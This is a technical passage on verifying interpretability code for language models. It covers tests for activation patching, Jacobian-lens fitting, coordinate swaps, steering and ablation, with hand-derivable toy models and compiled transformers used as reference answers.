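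Before patching, the researcher should check that the two prompts give different outputs, since otherwise the test passes even if the tool patches nothing. The test also passes if the tool reads and writes one layer too early, because replacing the whole stream works at every layer. A correct tool can fail the test if the model's later layers receive other information about the prompt, such as a second copy of the token embeddings, or if the model is generating text and reuses stored results from earlier tokens.

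### When the Jacobian is the identity

An identity case is a setting where a general formula must reduce to a simpler one. For example, the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens when J_ℓ = I. The two readouts should then match exactly, because each entry of Ih is the same entry of h times 1, plus zeros. *JLence* reports a maximum difference of 0.0 on two Qwen and two Gemma models, and the difference was also exactly 0 in another reimplementation, written for GPT-2.

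Hardware settings can prevent an exact match. On recent Nvidia processors, PyTorch can use a faster format called TF32, which keeps only the first 10 bits of each number's fractional part. Multiplying by the identity matrix then changes an entry of 1.2345678 to 1.234375. PyTorch disables TF32 for matrix multiplication by default, but a program may have enabled it.

A perfect score can also be weak evidence that the code is correct. Many programs multiply h by J and pass the result to the same function that computes the logit lens. With J = I, the test then compares that function with itself, so it passes even if the function leaves out the final normalisation.

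JLence covers this gap with another check, which applies the logit lens to the final residual stream vector and compares the result with the model's own logits, again with a maximum difference of 0.0. This tests whether the lens handles details that differ between models. Gemma 2, for example, replaces each logit x with 30·tanh(x/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Logits of 40 and 38 become about 26.1 and 25.6. A lens without this step ranks the words correctly but makes the first word about 7.4 times as likely as the second, instead of about 1.7 times.

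### The Jacobian at the target layer

Neither of these checks involves the code that fits J_ℓ. The correct output of that code is known for any model at one layer, the target layer, whose residual stream the program differentiates. The source and target vectors are the same there, so the derivative of a position's vector is I with respect to itself and zero with respect to any other position's vector.

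The average of these derivatives depends on how the program counts. A prompt with S positions has S(S+1)/2 pairs in which the target position is the same as the source or later. Only S of these pairs have equal positions, so the average over all pairs is

J_target = S·I / (S(S+1)/2) = 2/(S+1) · I

One convention averages over all pairs of source and target positions. For three tokens, this gives the sum of three identity matrices divided by six pairs, which is a matrix with 1/2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The reference code instead sums over target positions and averages only over the S source positions. Each source position contributes one identity matrix, so the average is I.

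JLence averages over pairs and reports exactly 2/(S+1) on the diagonal, while *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* sums first and reports 1.00000. Each program would fail the other's test even if its code were correct, so a test must state which convention it assumes.

For a prompt of 128 tokens, the two diagonals are about 0.0155 and 1, so they differ by a factor of 64.5. The readout hardly changes, because the final normalisation removes this factor. Steering with unscaled lens vectors does change, because the same α produces an edit 64.5 times as long under the second convention.

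The test also has to specify the target layer. The target is the second-to-last block in the Olmo lenses and the second-to-last layer in Gurnee and colleagues' default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These lenses would wrongly fail a test that checks for the identity at the last block.

All four of the Olmo developer's mistakes can pass the test under the convention that sums first. Each source position contributes one identity matrix, so the average is I whichever source positions the program includes, whichever target layer it uses, and whether it averages prompt by prompt or over all positions at once. If the program records the vector entering each block instead of the one leaving it, the source and the target shift together and still coincide.

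The average over pairs depends on the number of positions, so it exposes some of these mistakes. If the program uses only 123 of 128 positions as sources and targets, the diagonal is 2/124, or about 0.0161, instead of 0.0155. For two prompts of 3 and 9 tokens, averaging within each prompt and then across prompts gives 0.35, while pooling all the pairs gives about 0.24.

### Why sign and transpose errors survive

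A test can't detect an error that doesn't change its result. Steering with zero strength won't reveal a reversed sign, because h − 0·v and h + 0·v both equal h. A transposed Jacobian passes both the target-layer test and the J = I test, because any multiple of the identity equals its own transpose.

A reversed sign in the Jacobian is easier to find, but which test catches it depends on where the error is. If the readout code computes −Jh, the J = I test fails because it returns −h instead of h. If the error is in the fitting code, that test passes because it replaces the fitted matrix with I, but the target-layer test fails, with −1 on the diagonal instead of 1.

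The tester can detect an accidental transpose in the readout by using a matrix that isn't symmetric, such as one whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in row 1, column 2. Applied to h = (1, 2), this matrix gives (2, 0), while its transpose gives (0, 1). To detect the same error in the fitting code, the tester needs a model whose true Jacobian isn't symmetric, or a finite-difference check. To check the sign of a steering edit, the tester can add a small multiple of a token's lens vector to one activation. The token's lens score before normalisation must rise, and it must fall when the tester subtracts the same vector.

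A test from medical imaging has this weakness. *Jacobian coordinate system in itkDisplacementFieldTransform vs itkDisplacementFieldJacobianDeterminantFilter* is a forum thread about ITK, a library for analysing medical scans. When software aligns two scans, the determinant of the Jacobian measures how much each small region grows or shrinks. A developer used images of cubes to compare two ITK routines that compute this determinant. The results roughly agreed when the image axes matched the physical axes, but one seemed to change sign when two axes pointed the other way.

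The developer suspected that one routine omits the direction matrix, which converts derivatives along the image axes into derivatives along the physical axes. Suppose a region grows by 10% along each axis. The correct determinant is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331, an increase in volume of about 33%. If two axes are reversed and the direction matrix is omitted, growth along those axes is computed as shrinkage, and the determinant becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.891, a decrease of about 11%.

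The developer thought this might be a bug and noticed that ITK's existing test also appeared to use an identity transform. If the direction matrix in that test is the identity, both formulas give 1.331 for the same region, so the test would pass with or without the missing step.

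## Does the model hold the coordinates that the edit was meant to write?

The null-operation tests and the tests paired with them show whether an edit can change the model's output, but not whether it wrote the right numbers. The model's answer isn't a reliable check of that either, because even correct edits often fail to change it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After Gurnee and colleagues swap "spider" for "ant", it answers "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. If a swap fails on one prompt, the researcher can't tell from the answer whether the code is wrong or a correct swap failed.

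A read-back check measures the activation after the edit and compares it with the values that the edit was meant to write.

### The swap, worked through

The swap uses the coordinates c = V†h, where V = [v_s v_t] holds the lens vectors of the source and target words. It exchanges the two coordinates, written σ(c), and adds the resulting difference to h:

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

A correct swap meets two conditions:

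V†h_patched = σ(c)

h_patched − VV†h_patched = h − VV†h

The upper line requires the patched activation to have the exchanged coordinates. This follows from the formula because V†V is the identity whenever the two lens vectors aren't parallel, so V†h_patched = c + σ(c) − c = σ(c). The lower line requires the part of the activation perpendicular to both lens vectors to stay the same.

We can add a third entry to the vectors from the earlier swap example, so that v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2.6, 0.8, 5). The coordinates are still c = (2, 1), and the perpendicular part is (0, 0, 5). The swap gives (2.2, 1.6, 5). Applying V† to this vector returns (1, 2), and the perpendicular part is unchanged.

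Several errors change these readings:

| What the code does | Resulting activation | Coordinates read back |
|---|---|---|
| Correct swap | (2.2, 1.6, 5) | (1, 2) |
| Never writes the edit | (2.6, 0.8, 5) | (2, 1) |
| Uses Vᵀ in place of V† | (2.44, 1.12, 5) | (1.6, 1.4) |
| Subtracts the edit instead of adding it | (3, 0, 5) | (3, 0) |
| Returns Vσ(c) and drops the rest of h | (2.2, 1.6, 0) | (1, 2) |

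The coordinates in the last row are correct, so the error shows only in the perpendicular part. In a real model, this error would destroy nearly all of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues find that even the 25 or so lens vectors active at a time account for at most 10% of activation variance.

### Why the test vectors must overlap

The transpose error is easy to make. A figure caption in the paper by Gurnee and colleagues describes the coordinates as the activation's "projections" onto the two lens vectors. A programmer may take that to mean dot products, which are what Vᵀh gives. Here they are 2.6 and 2.2 instead of 2 and 1, because each dot product also picks up part of the other vector's contribution. For two vectors of length one whose cosine is ρ,

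Vᵀh = (c_s + ρc_t, ρc_s + c_t)

The two entries differ by (1 − ρ)(c_s − c_t) instead of c_s − c_t. The edit therefore keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − ρ of its intended size, which is 40% when ρ = 0.6. For this pair, a strength of 2.5 would exactly cancel the error. A researcher who tunes the strength by watching the model's answers might settle on that value and never find the bug.

If the vectors are perpendicular and have length one, Vᵀ and V† are the same matrix, so the faulty code passes a test that uses (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a model as wide as Olmo 3 7B, so the faulty edit comes within about 2% of its intended size, and a test with a 5% tolerance would accept it. The test needs two vectors that clearly overlap, such as a made-up pair with a cosine of 0.6.

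Before testing a swap at any strength other than 1, the tester has to decide what strength means. Gurnee and colleagues describe σ as exchanging the coordinates, "optionally scaled by a factor α". Read literally, that gives h + V(ασ(c) − c), and with α = 2 the coordinates in the example should read back as (2, 4), which leaves the source concept as strong as before the swap. Elsewhere they say α = 2 doubles both what they subtract and what they add, which gives h + αV(σ(c) − c) and a reading of (0, 3). The two formulas are identical at α = 1, so a test at that strength gives the same result for both. The choice may matter for replications, since doubling the strength raised the number of successful swaps in one of their experiments from 76 to 101 out of 192.

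### Where to read the activation

The test should read the coordinates from the activation that the next block receives. A check inside the hook tests whether h_patched was computed correctly, but not whether it reaches the next block. If the hook lacks a return statement or edits a 32-bit copy, the coordinates inside the hook are still (1, 2), but the next block receives (2, 1).

A PyTorch pre-hook is a function that runs just before a module and receives the module's input. To check an edit to the output of block 12, the tester attaches a pre-hook to block 13. For an edit to the last block's output, the pre-hook usually goes on the final normalisation. A second hook on block 12 itself is less reliable, because PyTorch runs a module's hooks in the order they were attached. If the recording hook was attached before the editing hook, it stores the old values and makes a correct edit look like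 a failure.

The tester also has to save a copy of the activation before the edit. If the editing hook overwrites the tensor in place, a stored reference to that tensor will point to the edited values. The before and after values will then be identical, and a correct edit will again seem to have done nothing.

Reading at the next block also helps to catch an edit at the wrong layer. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports confusing a block's input with its output. The result still matched a published lens with a cosine of 0.96, a difference small enough to pass for noise. If a swap meant for block 12's output edits its input instead, the coordinates are exactly right in the vector entering block 12. In the vector entering block 13, they will usually be somewhat off, for example (1.1, 1.9), because block 12 has processed them since the edit.

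The reading must come from the same forward pass as the reported logits. A hook may work in a separate test run that processes the whole prompt at once, but miss the new tokens when the experiment generates text one token at a time. The researcher should also check every prompt and position in the batch separately. With the earlier hook that edited only the first of eight prompts, the coordinates are (1, 2) for that prompt and (2, 1) for the other seven. Averaging over the batch would make this look like a weak edit.

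*JLence* lists four validation checks, which test the readout and the Jacobian but don't read any edit back. Its evidence that the swap works is that the model's answers change. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, exchanging "France" for "China" changed the answer about the continent from Europe to Asia with a probability of 0.96. This result rules out a hook that never writes, but an edit of the wrong size could also have produced it.

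### Rounding in 16-bit formats

When the model runs in 16-bit numbers, the coordinates can't be expected to match exactly because the patched vector is rounded. In bfloat16, the vector (2.2, 1.6, 5) becomes (2.203125, 1.6015625, 5), and its coordinates read back as about (1.002, 2.002). A tolerance of 0.01 accepts these coordinates and still rejects the transpose error by a wide margin.

The tolerance should depend on the size of the activation, because rounding affects the whole vector, not just the edit. Rounding to bfloat16 changes each entry by at most about 0.4%, so for an activation of length 100, the rounding error has a length of at most about 0.4. That is small compared with an edit of length 20, but it could hide much of an edit of length 1.

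The problem is worse when the lens vectors are similar. If two vectors of length one have cosine ρ, the pseudoinverse can magnify an error in h by up to 1/√(1 − ρ), which is 1.6 for ρ = 0.6 and 10 for ρ = 0.99. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues exchange "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", and the two vectors in each pair are probably similar. The tester should compute V† and the readings with at least 32-bit numbers, even if the model uses 16-bit numbers.

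A failed reading is sometimes correct because the edit has disappeared. In bfloat16, for instance, adding 0.05 to an entry of 20 gives 20 again. Rounding can erase a small steering edit from the largest entries of an activation in the same way, so that part of the edit never reaches the model.

### A mistake shared by writing and reading

The program uses V both to write the coordinates and to read them back, so an error in V can pass unnoticed. Suppose the program stores v_t as (6, 8, 0), which has the right direction but is ten times too long. The coordinates of h are now (2, 0.1), and the swap produces (12.1, 16, 5). Reading the coordinates back gives the expected (0.1, 2), and the perpendicular part is still (0, 0, 5). But the edit's length is 17.9 instead of 0.89, about twenty times too large.

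Real mismatches are likely to be smaller. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* suggests that English tokens may have slightly longer unembedding vectors than tokens in other languages, which could make their lens vectors longer too. In the example, a v_t that is 20% too long makes the edit about 30% larger.

It isn't clear which length is right. Gurnee and colleagues write that, to swap "Soccer" for "Rugby", they subtract the projection onto one lens vector and add "an equal-magnitude projection" onto the other. This fits the formula only if the two vectors have the same length. In the example, the swap removes and adds pieces of length 1 when both vectors have length one, but with the overlong v_t it removes a piece of length 1.9 and adds one of length 19. Yet in their methods section they define the lens vectors as rows of W_U J_ℓ, which can differ in length, and put them into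 V without mentioning any rescaling. The README of *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, covers fitting, applying and displaying a lens but not swapping.

A programmer who follows the sentence about soccer and rugby instead of the formula can also get the edit wrong. The projection of h onto v_s has length 2.6. Removing all of it and adding 2.6·v_t gives (1.56, 2.88, 5), whose coordinates are (−0.6, 3.6) instead of (1, 2). The read-back check catches this error because the edit does not swap the coordinates.

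Other work uses different conventions. *J-Comm* (2026), which describes a way for language models to exchange internal states, scales every lens vector to length one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a comparison of language and vision models, defines the vectors without that scaling. JLence has a function for unit-length lens vectors in the same file as its swap, but its README doesn't specify whether the swap uses them. The description of *Jacobian Lens Playground* doesn't specify this either.

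*J-Comm* and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* also build the final normalisation into the lens vectors. This step rescales the vector and, in many models, multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Multiplying the unembedding row by the gains accounts for this, but it changes the row's direction as well as its length. With gains of 1 and 3, the row (1, 1) becomes (1, 3), and the cosine between the two is 0.89. Gemma models add one to the stored number to get the gain, so a program that uses the stored number as the gain gets the wrong direction. The read-back check passes in all these cases, and also when V contains the vectors for the wrong words.

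The tester therefore needs measurements that don't rely on V alone. One is the length of the whole activation. If both lens vectors have the same length, exchanging the coordinates can't change it, because

‖h_patched‖² − ‖h‖² = (c_s² − c_t²)(‖v_t‖² − ‖v_s‖²)

and the second bracket is then zero. In the example, the length is 5.69 before and after the correct swap, but the overlong v_t raises it to 20.7. This test applies only at strength 1 and assumes that the vectors are meant to have equal lengths.

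The tester can also check the edit with the lens readout, which computes a word's score from W_U and J_ℓ without using V. The tester takes the scores of the source and target words before normalisation, with any gains included, and divides each by the length of its lens vector. A correct swap of unit-length vectors exchanges these two numbers, here from 2.6 and 2.2 to 2.2 and 2.6. The overlong vector fails the check because it gives 12.1 and 20.1, and a V built for the wrong words would also fail. This check can miss an error in J_ℓ, because V and the readout both depend on that matrix. To find such an error, the tester needs a model whose true Jacobian can be worked out separately.

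### Steering and ablation

For steering, the tester subtracts the hook's input from the activation that the next block receives. The difference must be αv at every steered position and zero elsewhere. With α = 0.5 and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), it should be (0.3, 0.4, 0) at each steered position. Checking only the difference's dot product with v would miss any change the hook makes perpendicular to v.

Projection ablation removes the component of h along v, so the dot product of v with the result must be zero, and everything perpendicular to v must stay the same. The correct formula is h − (v·h / v·v)v. Programmers often leave out the division by v·v, which works only when v has length one. For example, if v = (6, 8, 0) and its dot product with h is 22, the correct formula changes the dot product to 0, while the formula without the division changes it to −2,178.

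Removing several directions one after another can also fail. In the swap example, removing v_s from h leaves (0, 0.8, 5), and then removing v_t gives (−0.384, 0.288, 5), which again has a component along v_s. The formula h − VV†h removes both directions at once and leaves (0, 0, 5). Gurnee and colleagues ablate the ten most active lens vectors at each position and describe this as zeroing the projection onto each, which could mean either method. JLence removes the whole subspace at once. The tester should check all the dot products after the last removal, rather than checking each one right after its direction is removed.

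Part of a concept can remain after an ablation even when the reading is zero. The review argues that lens vectors are noisy estimates of the directions a model uses, so an ablation removes only a fraction of the concept. Suppose the model stores a concept as (10, 0) and the lens vector is (0.8, 0.6), a cosine of 0.8. A correctly coded ablation leaves (3.6, −4.8). The dot product with the lens vector is now zero, but 36% of the concept remains and the edit has added an unrelated component.

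### Edits at several layers

A value that the edit wrote correctly at one layer may be different a few layers later, because each block adds to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that later blocks can write a concept back into the lens coordinates. When they swapped only the part of a concept's representation that lies outside its lens vectors, the model's answer changed to match the swap on 28% of 90 prompts. When they also held the concept's lens coordinates at their values from the unedited run, the rate fell to 6%. A reading taken several layers after an edit therefore shows how the model responded and doesn't test whether the edit wrote the correct value.

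Researchers often repeat an edit over a band of layers to counter this. For steering, each reading has to be compared with the input to that layer's own hook, because a comparison with the unedited run would also include what the earlier edits added. If the blocks passed every addition on unchanged, steering ten layers along the same direction with strength α would add a total of 10α by the last layer.

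Repeating a swap is riskier, because a second swap undoes the first. Suppose the coordinates in the unedited run are (2, 1) after layer 10 and (2.5, 1) after layer 11. A swap at layer 10 writes (1, 2), which layer 11 turns into (1.2, 2.1). Swapping again after layer 11 gives (2.1, 1.2), which is close to the unedited values. Over an even number of layers, the edits can largely cancel.

To avoid this, the program can take the coordinates from an unedited run, exchange them and write the result at every layer:

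h_patched = h + V(σ(c_clean) − V†h)

At layer 11 this gives (1, 2.5), whatever the previous block did to the earlier edit. Gurnee and colleagues describe several of their swaps as "clamped", which probably means something like this, because they also use that word for holding coordinates at their values from the unedited run. JLence swaps over 16 layers in its largest model. Its edits clearly don't cancel, but its README doesn't explain how it handles repeated edits.

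The check must also take its expected values from the unedited run. If it only tests whether each hook exchanged the coordinates it received, the cancelling version passes at every layer. Each layer needs its own V because the lens vectors change with depth.

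## Which models have Jacobians that can be worked out by hand?

A read-back check can miss an error in J_ℓ itself. To find such an error, the tester can run the fitting code on a model small enough for a person to derive its Jacobian by hand. The code should reproduce every entry of the derived matrix, which serves as an analytic oracle.

### Two linear layers

The simplest useful model has a residual stream with two entries and no attention, normalisation or MLP. Each layer multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix W and adds the result back:

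h_next = h + Wh = (I + W)h

The Jacobian of one layer is I + W. The Jacobian of several layers is the product of theirs, with the last layer on the left. Let W₁ have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so that the first layer adds the second entry to the first. Let W₂ have the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), so that the second layer adds twice the first entry to the second. An input (a, b) then becomes (a + b, b) and finally (a + b, 2a + 3b). The coefficients are the entries of J = (I + W₂)(I + W₁), and each common mistake gives a different matrix:

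| What the code does | Rows of the result |
|---|---|
| Correct calculation | (1, 1) and (2, 3) |
| Transposes J | (1, 2) and (1, 3) |
| Multiplies the layers in the wrong order | (3, 1) and (2, 1) |
| Adds the layers up, as I + W₁ + W₂ | (1, 1) and (2, 1) |
| Leaves out the residual connection | (0, 0) and (0, 2) |
| Starts one layer too late | (1, 0) and (2, 1) |

Code that computes one Jacobian per layer and multiplies them can get the order wrong, but code that relies on backpropagation is unlikely to. Adding the layers up changes only one of the four entries, so the tester should compare every entry, not just the overall size of the matrix.

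If the 2 in W₂ were a 1, J would have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). This matrix is symmetric, so a program that mistakenly transposes J would pass the test. A program that multiplies the weight matrices in the wrong order would still fail, because it would return the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Small, tidy weight matrices can easily produce a symmetric J, so a tester should check that J differs from its transpose before relying on the test.

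Random weights nearly always give an asymmetric J, but small whole-number weights also let us check for an exact match, because computers store them without rounding, even in 16-bit formats.

It also helps to give every axis a different length, for example two coordinates, three positions and five vocabulary words. Code that confuses positions with coordinates will then usually crash. Different lengths won't catch a transposed J, because J is square at any model width.

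### From the Jacobian to a lens vector

Suppose a token has the unembedding row u = (1, 0). Before normalisation, its lens score for an activation h is

u · (Jh) = (Jᵀu) · h

The lens vector is therefore Jᵀu = (1, 1), the first row of J. A programmer who mistakenly computes Ju gets (1, 2), the first column. With the symmetric version of J, both calculations give (1, 1).

This mistake is easy to make because papers and programs write vectors differently. The lens vectors are the rows of W_U J_ℓ, so each one is uJ, where u is a row of W_U. If u is written as a column, the same vector is Jᵀu. The readout needs the transpose when vectors are rows instead. Programs usually store activations as rows, so the formula Jh becomes `h @ J.T` in Python. For h = (1, 2), the correct result is (3, 8), while `h @ J` gives (5, 7).

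Steering the small model would hardly distinguish the wrong lens vector from the correct one. When both are scaled to length one, the correct vector (1, 1) raises the first entry of the final activation by 1.41, and the wrong vector (1, 2) raises it by 1.34, or 95% as much. Both vectors also pass the sign check described earlier, which requires the token's score to rise after the edit, so telling them apart requires a comparison with the derived numbers.

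### Normalisation and softmax

A linear model has the same Jacobian at every input. A program that takes the derivative at the wrong activation, such as one left over from the previous prompt, therefore gets the right answer by accident. The test model needs a nonlinear part to catch this error.

RMS normalisation, which Llama and many other models use, divides a vector x with d entries by its root mean square r, where r² = |x|²/d. Changing x_j changes both the numerator and r. The derivative of r with respect to x_j is x_j/(dr), and the quotient rule then gives

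J_norm = (1/r)(I − xxᵀ/|x|²)

For x = (3, 4), |x|² is 25 and r is 5/√2, or about 3.54. The matrix in brackets has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), so J_norm has the rows (0.181, −0.136) and (−0.136, 0.102). Multiplying J_norm by x gives zero, because making x longer doesn't change the normalised vector. Real implementations add a tiny constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.000001 barely changes r for (3, 4) but increases it by about 4% for (0.003, 0.004), so the tester should set the constant to zero or include it in the formula.

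In a softmax, raising one score raises its own probability and lowers the others. If p is the vector of probabilities, the Jacobian is

J_softmax = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the rows of the Jacobian are (0.25, −0.15, −0.10), (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) and (−0.10, −0.06, 0.16). Each row sums to zero because adding the same number to all scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

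Both matrices are symmetric, so a test using either one alone can't detect a transpose. Learned gains make J_norm asymmetric if they differ. With gains of 1 and 3, the second row of J_norm becomes (−0.407, 0.305) while the first stays the same.

The normalisation can also come after the two linear layers. Those layers map the input (5, −2) to (3, 4), so the full Jacobian is J_norm at (3, 4) times J. Its rows are (−0.091, −0.226) and (0.068, 0.170). A program that evaluates J_norm at the original input (5, −2) instead gets (0.217, 0.308) and (0.543, 0.770), and all four entries are wrong. This small model can therefore expose both a mistaken transpose and a derivative evaluated at the wrong point.

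### A layer that mixes positions

None of these models has more than one token position, so they can't test the average over target positions t′ ≥ t. For that, the tester can add a layer that moves information between three positions with fixed attention weights:

h_out,t′ = h_t′ + Σ A(t′, t) M h_t, summed over t ≤ t′

The matrix M determines what moves between positions, and A(t′, t) is the weight that position t′ gives to position t. Let the rows of A be (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Each row sums to 1, as attention weights do. The Jacobian from t to t′ is A(t′, t)M, plus I if the two positions are the same. Every way of averaging these Jacobians gives some multiple of I plus some multiple of M:

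| How the code averages | Multiple of I | Multiple of M |
|---|---|---|
| Over all six valid pairs equally | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sums over targets, then averages over sources | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Averages over targets for each source, then over sources | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Uses only pairs with t′ = t | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Uses only pairs with t′ > t | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Divides by all nine pairs, including impossible ones | 0.33 | 0.33 |

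Gurnee and colleagues' pseudocode sums over targets, which differs from the plain average over pairs only in scale. Their formula can also reasonably be read as averaging over targets separately for each source, but this changes the balance between I and M as well as the scale, so it can change which word comes first. They also tested variants restricted to t′ = t and t′ > t, so a programmer might select one of these by mistake.

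The averages over all positions don't depend on how the model distributes its attention, because every row of A sums to 1 and the weights always add up to 3. A program that confuses source and target positions can therefore still get the right average. To catch this error, the tester should check the sum for each source position before the program averages. The multiples of M should be 1.75, 0.75 and 0.5, whereas adding up the weights for each target gives 1, 1 and 1. Leaving out the first position, another option in the paper, also makes the average depend on A. The result under the pseudocode's convention is then I + 0.625M.

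In a real model, the attention weights depend on the activations, which adds a term to the derivative. For example, suppose two positions hold one number each, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −2. The second position receives ph₁ + (1 − p)h₂, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−h₁)) is the weight on the first position and equals 0.5 at h₁ = 0. The derivative with respect to h₁ is 0.5 if p is held fixed. Letting p vary with h₁ adds p(1 − p)(h₁ − h₂) = 0.5, for a total of 1.

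A test that expects 1 will catch a program that accidentally blocks this part of the derivative, but some programs block it on purpose. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a version of the lens with fixed attention patterns and found that it can increase the causal effect of the lens vectors.

### An exact relation for full-size models

Nobody can write down the Jacobian of a full-size language model, but a related matrix must satisfy an equation that a tester can check. If doubling or tripling a function's input always doubles or triples its output, then f(cx) = cf(x) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

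J(x)x = f(x)

If a network uses ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, and has no biases (constants that a layer adds to its output), its prediction for one input exactly equals a weighted sum of that input's features. The weights are the entries of the network's Jacobian at that input. Arcadia Science (2025), a biology research organisation, expresses predictions this way.

Multiplying a transformer's Jacobian by its input doesn't give its output. RMS normalisation, for example, divides the input by its root mean square, r. For the input (3, 4), the output is (0.849, 1.131), but the ordinary Jacobian times the input is zero. If the program treats r as a constant while computing the derivative, the Jacobian is I/r, and multiplying it by (3, 4) gives the output exactly.

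The same trick works for the gates in a transformer's MLP. The Swish function multiplies x by a gate, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 2, the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Holding the gate fixed gives a derivative of 0.881, and multiplying that by x gives the output. The ordinary derivative is 1.091, and multiplying that by x gives 2.182 instead.

If the program also holds the attention weights fixed and the model has no biases, every remaining step is linear. The output y must then equal the sum over input positions of each position's Jacobian times its input vector:

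y = Σ J⁺_i x_i

The plus sign marks a Jacobian that the program computes with these quantities fixed. Fixing them affects the derivative but not the model's output.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) tested this equation on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and several other model families, up to a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the sum reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ in 16-bit numbers. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, from later that year, reported a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit numbers, on models up to Qwen 3 14B. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output. The sum's error fell with each more precise number format, as expected if rounding is the only cause. A mistake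 in the code would have left an error of about the same size in all three formats.

The equation also holds from any intermediate layer to the final one, if the sum includes the residual stream at every position the target can attend to. Researchers can therefore use it to test a Jacobian program on the model they plan to study. The sum will be wrong if the program transposes a matrix, omits a position, or records the vector entering a block while differentiating with respect to the one leaving it.

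The tester can check this without computing the full matrices. She picks any vector w and runs backpropagation once from w · y, which gives a gradient g_i at each position. The sum of g_i · x_i over all positions must equal w · y. In the two-layer linear model with h = (1, 2) and w = (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 1), and its dot product with h is 3, the first entry of the output (3, 8).

Many wrong matrices satisfy the full equation too. In the same example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (8, 0) also turns (1, 2) into (3, 8). The equation checks the Jacobian only in the direction of the actual input. A stricter test stores the fixed quantities from one run and keeps them in place while feeding other vectors through the network. The network is then linear, so the same matrices must predict the output for every new input.

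When a model has biases, its Jacobian times the input no longer equals the output. For f(x) = 3x + 1 at x = 2, the derivative times the input is 6, while the output is 7. GPT-2 has biases throughout, so a correct program will fail this test on it. The tester can set the biases to zero, since the test checks the code and the model's answers don't matter.

Passing this test doesn't show that J_ℓ is right. The Jacobian lens uses ordinary derivatives, which include terms from changes in normalisation, gates and attention weights, and the test doesn't check those terms. It also checks only one prompt at a time, so it doesn't test the averaging.

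Accidentally leaving the quantities fixed afterwards would cause a silent error. With r fixed, the Jacobian predicts that lengthening (3, 4) lengthens the normalised vector, but the normalised vector doesn't change. Golden notes that the fixed Jacobian reproduces the output only at the exact input used to compute it and changes greatly at nearby inputs. It therefore can't predict the effect of a steering edit.

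### Transformers compiled from known programs

Testing a patching tool requires a different kind of oracle, one that identifies which components affect the answer. A trained model doesn't provide this information. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, which gives testers a model whose workings are known. The paper compares interpretability research without such models to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

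Suppose the program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. For the input "x a x x", the marks are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the answer at the last position is 0.75. If the tester patches in the first mark from a run on "a a x x", which is 0, the answer must fall to 0.5. Patching a component the program doesn't use must not change the answer.

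Compiled weights don't look like trained ones, and *Tracr* concedes that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 transformers trained with a method that pushes each attention head and MLP to play the role of a known part of a compiled model. One additional model, with 6 layers and 4 heads per layer, performs a simplified version of the "Mary and John" task that pbalogh used on GPT-2. Training matches the known circuit only approximately, so the tester needs to set a tolerance, since patching an irrelevant component may cause a small change where a compiled model would show none.

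A correct answer doesn't show which components produced it. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the source program from compiled weights. It reproduced the program exactly in just over 30% of test cases, but more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the original. Because different programs can give the same outputs, a tester has to compare a patching tool's results with the particular program compiled into the weights, one component at a time.

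Compiled models are less suitable for testing Jacobians. The programs they implement often need sharp choices, such as attending to one token and ignoring the rest. If an attention weight p is 0.9999, its derivative with respect to its score is p(1 − p), or about 0.0001. A small change to the score then barely changes the weight, although replacing the token could move all the attention elsewhere. A correct Jacobian can therefore be close to zero for a component that patching correctly identifies as essential.

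### Errors that small models don't expose

A model that the tester writes in ten lines doesn't use the library's layers, so it can't reveal a hook that mishandles their output or attaches to the wrong side of a block. One remedy is to create a tiny Llama model with the same library and overwrite some of its weights. Setting the queries and keys to zero makes each position attend equally to itself and all earlier ones. Setting the last matrix of each MLP to zero switches the MLPs off. With normalisation gains of one, a single layer then computes

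h_out,t′ = h_t′ + (1/t′) Σ M norm(h_t), summed over t ≤ t′

The model's Jacobian from position t to position t′ is (1/t′) M J_norm(h_t), plus the identity matrix I when t = t′. The tester can calculate this from the formulas above and run the real fitting code unchanged.

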